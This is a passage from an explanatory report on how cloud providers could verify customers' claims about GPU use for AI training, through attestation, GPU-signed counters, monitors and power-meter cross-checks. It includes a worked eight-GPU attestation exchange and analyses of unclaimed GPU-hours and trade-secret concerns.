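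If a share *f* of the stretches is false, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 5% of the transcript's stretches were false, checking 60 at random would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. For a transcript of 1,000 stretches, those checks would mean repeating 6% of the training. The comparison with the transcript would have to allow for small rounding differences between runs. Even a perfect transcript shows only that the declared training took place, and the customer may have done other work as well.

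### Counters signed by the GPU

A count made by the GPU itself would include all the work it did, whatever code the customer ran. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that counts clock cycles or some other measure of activity. The chip creates a pair of keys, shares the public one before the measurements begin, and signs the readings with the private one. The verifier doesn't have to review the customer's software but must trust the chip's design and firmware.

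No NVIDIA GPU is known to carry workload claims to the provider through attestation. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that the H100 has no tamper-resistant log and that a privileged host can reset or forge its counters. In confidential mode, the customer's driver could presumably tamper with the counters, which is worse if the customer is making the claim.

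NVIDIA would need an operation counter that only goes up, that no driver can change, and that the GPU includes in its signed report. Separate totals for each number format would make the count more useful. O'Gara and colleagues think some mechanisms of this kind may need only new firmware or drivers, but nobody outside NVIDIA can say whether that is true of this counter on the H100 or B200.

An hourly total would reveal much less than the detailed performance counters that NVIDIA turned off, because at 13 milliseconds per decode step, it would combine about 277,000 steps into one number. The total would still show how busy a service was, but the provider would need a second source of evidence to tell whether the GPU was training.

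| | Single-purpose server | Monitor | GPU counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider must trust | Processor and GPU makers, and the source code review | Processor and GPU makers, and the monitor | GPU maker |
| What it learns | Public source code, kind of work, possibly a hash of the weights | Kind of work and a range of operations | Total operations, possibly by number format |
| Does the claim cover everything the GPU did? | Yes | Only if the monitor sees all GPU work | Yes |
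| What exists in December 2026 | Attestation, build tools and design principles | A one-GPU prototype with a fixed list of operations | Signed reports without counters |
| What is missing | A fast, restricted server and regular reviews | A view of arbitrary GPU work | A tamper-resistant counter |

### One exchange in full

Suppose a customer spends a day training an 8-billion-parameter model on one server with eight B200s. The confidential machine runs a monitor that the provider has approved, and the monitor can see all the GPU work. The model processes 12.5 billion tokens, so the monitor calculates 6 × 8 billion × 12.5 billion = 6 × 10^20 operations. To avoid revealing the exact figure, it reports a range:

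| Part of the claim | Value |
|---|---|
| Job type | Training |
| GPUs | 8 |
| Time window | December 3, 00:00 to 24:00 UTC |
| Operations | 5 × 10^20 to 7 × 10^20 |
| Number format | 16-bit |

When the monitor started, it created a signing key and put the key's hash in its first processor report, which the provider kept. At the end of the day, they complete the exchange as follows:

1. The provider sends a new random number, *R*.
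2. The monitor combines *R* with its public key, *K*, to calculate a random number for the GPUs, *g* = hash(*R*, *K*). Each of the eight GPUs returns a signed report containing *g*.
3. The monitor writes the claim, signs it, and calculates *F* = hash(*R*, *K*, claim, eight GPU reports). It puts *F* in the free field of a new processor report, which the processor signs.
4. The customer's machine returns the claim, *K* and all nine reports with their certificates.
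5. The provider checks the signatures and certificates, including whether the manufacturers have revoked any of them. It compares the firmware and launch measurements with its reference values, which must cover the monitor. It then recalculates *g* and *F*.
6. The provider compares the claim with its own records. The GPU identity numbers must match the eight GPUs in that server, and the machine must have run for the whole time window. The ceiling for eight B200s over one day is about 1.56 × 10^21 operations at the 16-bit peak, so the claimed range corresponds to 32 to 45% utilization, which is plausible.

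Spina and colleagues require the link between *g* and the processor's random number so that the verifier can confirm that the processor and GPU reports belong to the same check. Reports from an earlier check would fail because they contain a different *R*. If the customer changed the claim after the processor signed the report, *F* would no longer match. If the customer used a report from a GPU elsewhere, the provider would see that the identity number didn't match a GPU it had assigned.

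The new random number proves only that the reports are recent. The provider also has to know that the monitor ran all day. The key helps show this, because a restarted monitor would create a new key. The draft from Spina and colleagues likewise numbers its messages and requires a completely new check after every restart.

This exchange wouldn't take long, since producing the attestation evidence took about a second in two *PAL*M* tests on a machine with one GPU. *PAL*M* also checked its protocol with software that searches for ways to forge evidence, and found none under assumptions that exclude physical attacks and side channels. Intel already has a combined check of processor and GPU reports, so the missing parts are the monitor, a standard format for claims and a list of approved software.

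### Work that no claim covers

An honest claim about one server reveals nothing about the server next to it. Suppose a customer rents 64 B200s in eight servers for 30 days, or 46,080 GPU-hours. Six servers send valid claims that they only did inference, and the other two send nothing. The provider can calculate the largest amount of computation that the claims leave unexplained:

unexplained operations ≤ (rented GPU-seconds − covered GPU-seconds) × peak operations per second

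The six valid claims cover 34,560 GPU-hours and leave 11,520 unaccounted for. At the B200's 16-bit peak, the unaccounted hours are enough for 9.3 × 10^22 operations, or twice that in an 8-bit format. At 40% utilization, they would allow about 60 times as much training as the one-day job in the example above, and the claims don't rule this out.

The provider has to start from its own allocation records and ask for a claim for every GPU and every hour. A customer can't hide a machine from these records, because the provider started it. The claims have to cover every hour because a server could run approved software during the day and something else at night. To switch, the customer would have to restart the machine with different software, and the provider would see the restart.

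Work can also go unclaimed on a GPU that did send a claim. In the one-day training job, the declared operations used less than half of the server's peak capacity. A transcript would show that the job ran, but not that the GPUs did nothing else. A restricted server prevents other work by design, and a GPU counter would include that work in its total. A monitor can rule out other work only if it records everything the GPU runs.

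A customer may say that some of its GPUs are idle. Usually the provider can check this with a power meter, or take the GPUs back if the customer doesn't need them. Monfared and colleagues offer another test for cases where neither the host nor the GPU's firmware is trustworthy. They filled 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and sent the GPU challenges at unpredictable times. The GPU had to answer each challenge by computing a hash that repeatedly looked up parts of the data. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory instead of on the GPU. When the researchers also ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the GPU, part of the data no longer fit, and the answers slowed.

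A prompt answer therefore suggests that the data still occupies 60 GB of GPU memory. On an 80 GB card, this leaves 20 GB, which can hold the training state of a model with at most about 1.4 billion parameters. The method can't tell GPUs of the same model apart, so the provider should challenge all the supposedly idle GPUs at once to keep one from answering for another. Monfared and colleagues give no error rates and don't report a test in confidential mode. The customer would also have to agree to run the test program.

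Their other tests measure how long a GPU takes to solve puzzles, since it solves them more slowly when it is busy with something else. These tests don't need trusted firmware either, but they use a lot of power and slow down the customer's work.

A provider cannot see what its customer does elsewhere. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a company could split a training run among several providers. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centers keep registers of what their chips did, so that a verifier could check whether the unexplained chip-hours were enough for a forbidden training run. For a customer with several providers, this would work only if someone combined the providers' registers and customers could not conceal their total use by opening several accounts. Meeting those conditions is mostly an administrative problem that better attestation signatures won't solve.

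### Comparing claims with meters

A provider's physical measurements are more useful once the provider has a claim to compare them with. It can then check whether the power and traffic fit what the customer declared, instead of working out what an unknown job is doing.

| Claim | Measurement that would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|
| The GPUs were idle | Server power well above the idle level |
| The server only did inference | Repeated large writes to storage, all about the same size |
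| The server used one fixed model | Frequent transfers as large as the model's weights |
| The customer trained one model all day | Long periods without the regular drops in power |
| The operations were within a certain range | Energy use too low for the minimum or too high for the maximum |

Any of these mismatches gives the provider a specific question to ask the customer, but none proves that the customer lied. An inference service might move a large KV cache, for example.

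A claim can also supply facts that the provider can't measure. Kimpson and colleagues' limit on undeclared work became much tighter once the inspector knew the number format, the clock speed, where the data was stored and how much energy the declared work took. A monitor inside the machine could report the format and clock speed, though it might have to infer where the data was stored. The provider could measure the energy without seeing the code by reading the power meter while the customer repeated a short part of the job in a confidential machine.

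Attestation could also help with Kimpson's detector for undeclared work, which depends on an honest reference recording of the GPU's electrical current. The provider could trust the reference if the machine ran a restricted server with a valid attestation report during the recording. The provider could then use the power probe to watch for changes between attestation checks.

The two kinds of evidence also fail in different ways, so a customer that wanted to deceive the provider would have to fake both. Forging a claim with a stolen signing key wouldn't change the reading on a power meter, and disguising the power pattern wouldn't alter a restricted server's measurement.

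### Can a claim keep up with changing code?

AI developers constantly change their software, so a list of approved programs would soon be out of date. This is a serious problem for training and a smaller one for inference, where a company may run the same server program on thousands of GPUs for weeks.

A provider could ask for claims only from inference servers and treat all other GPU-hours as possible training. If a customer had 10,000 GPUs and ran approved inference software on 9,000 of them, the provider would count the other 1,000 as possible training. The customer's researchers could run whatever they liked on those 1,000, as long as their total computation stayed below the amount that concerned the provider. This seems more realistic than monitoring arbitrary training code, and it needs no new hardware. It works less well for a company that uses most of its GPUs for training.

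### Trade secrets

Even a short claim that includes the range of operations gives the provider, which may be a competitor, an idea of how much a customer spent on training. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth and Tschofenig, 2026) warns more broadly that whoever checks or relies on attestation could use it to extract information that the other side would rather keep private. A large cloud provider could start by asking whether a job is training and later demand the model's size, because customers have few alternatives.

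Customers can limit what they reveal by using wide ranges and a fixed claim format. An independent verifier could also check the details and tell the provider only whether the claim passed.

Imamura's proposal would let a customer prove something about a program to the provider without revealing the source code. One protected program compiles the secret source and signs a statement linking it to the finished program. A second protected program runs an agreed test on the same source and signs the result. Both protected programs are public, so the provider can verify them, and matching hashes show that they examined the same source. The provider has to specify the test in advance, because the customer could otherwise run many tests and present only the good results.

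Imamura's prototype only checks the syntax of Python scripts and scans them for security flaws. Deciding whether a program can train a model is much harder, and nobody seems to have built a test that does it.

### Dependence on chipmakers

Every signed claim depends on Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. According to MITRE, GPU evidence on managed cloud services currently goes through a service run by the GPU's manufacturer, and checking it directly against the hardware is still on vendors' roadmaps. Even a verifier on the customer's own machine needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation service. GPU counters would increase this dependence, because only NVIDIA would know exactly what they counted.

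A cloud provider can tolerate this reliance on NVIDIA because it already buys NVIDIA's hardware and runs its firmware. A foreign government might be less willing to rely on an American company's signature, and would have more reason to want power meters or tests like those of Monfared and colleagues.

Monfared and colleagues also argue that researchers have broken protected environments too often for oversight to rely on them. The risk depends on who has access to the machine. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) excludes physical tampering because it assumes the cloud provider controls access to the hardware. That assumption suits claims made by remote customers, but not claims made by a company that runs its own data center. For such cases, Imamura recommends having a neutral party host the machines that check software.

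### Why would a customer agree?

Sending claims creates extra work for a customer and reveals something about its business. Current law gives customers little reason to do it, because the US rule on remote access doesn't depend on whether a customer trains a model.

Customers might make these claims to avoid false accusations, because most of a detector's flags can be wrong when few jobs are training runs. A customer with a valid claim could show that a flag was wrong without revealing its code, and a provider might agree not to monitor its power use in detail. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a larger benefit, which is that governments might allow chip sales to more countries if they could verify what buyers do with the chips. Governments would probably demand a very high level of confidence first.

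Restricted inference servers are the most likely to spread without new rules, because customers have their own reasons to want them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite recommendations from RAND, an American research organization, for protecting the weights of models with dangerous capabilities. Under those recommendations, code that handles the weights at the highest security levels has to be specified in advance, audited and signed. Users also benefit if they can confirm that a service doesn't store their prompts. A company that had already built such a server for security could give its provider the source code and measurement at little extra cost.

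Attesting to a training run gives the customer no similar advantage. A company that wanted to hide one would not send a claim, and the provider could only count those GPU-hours as unexplained. Any consequences would depend on the contract or the law.
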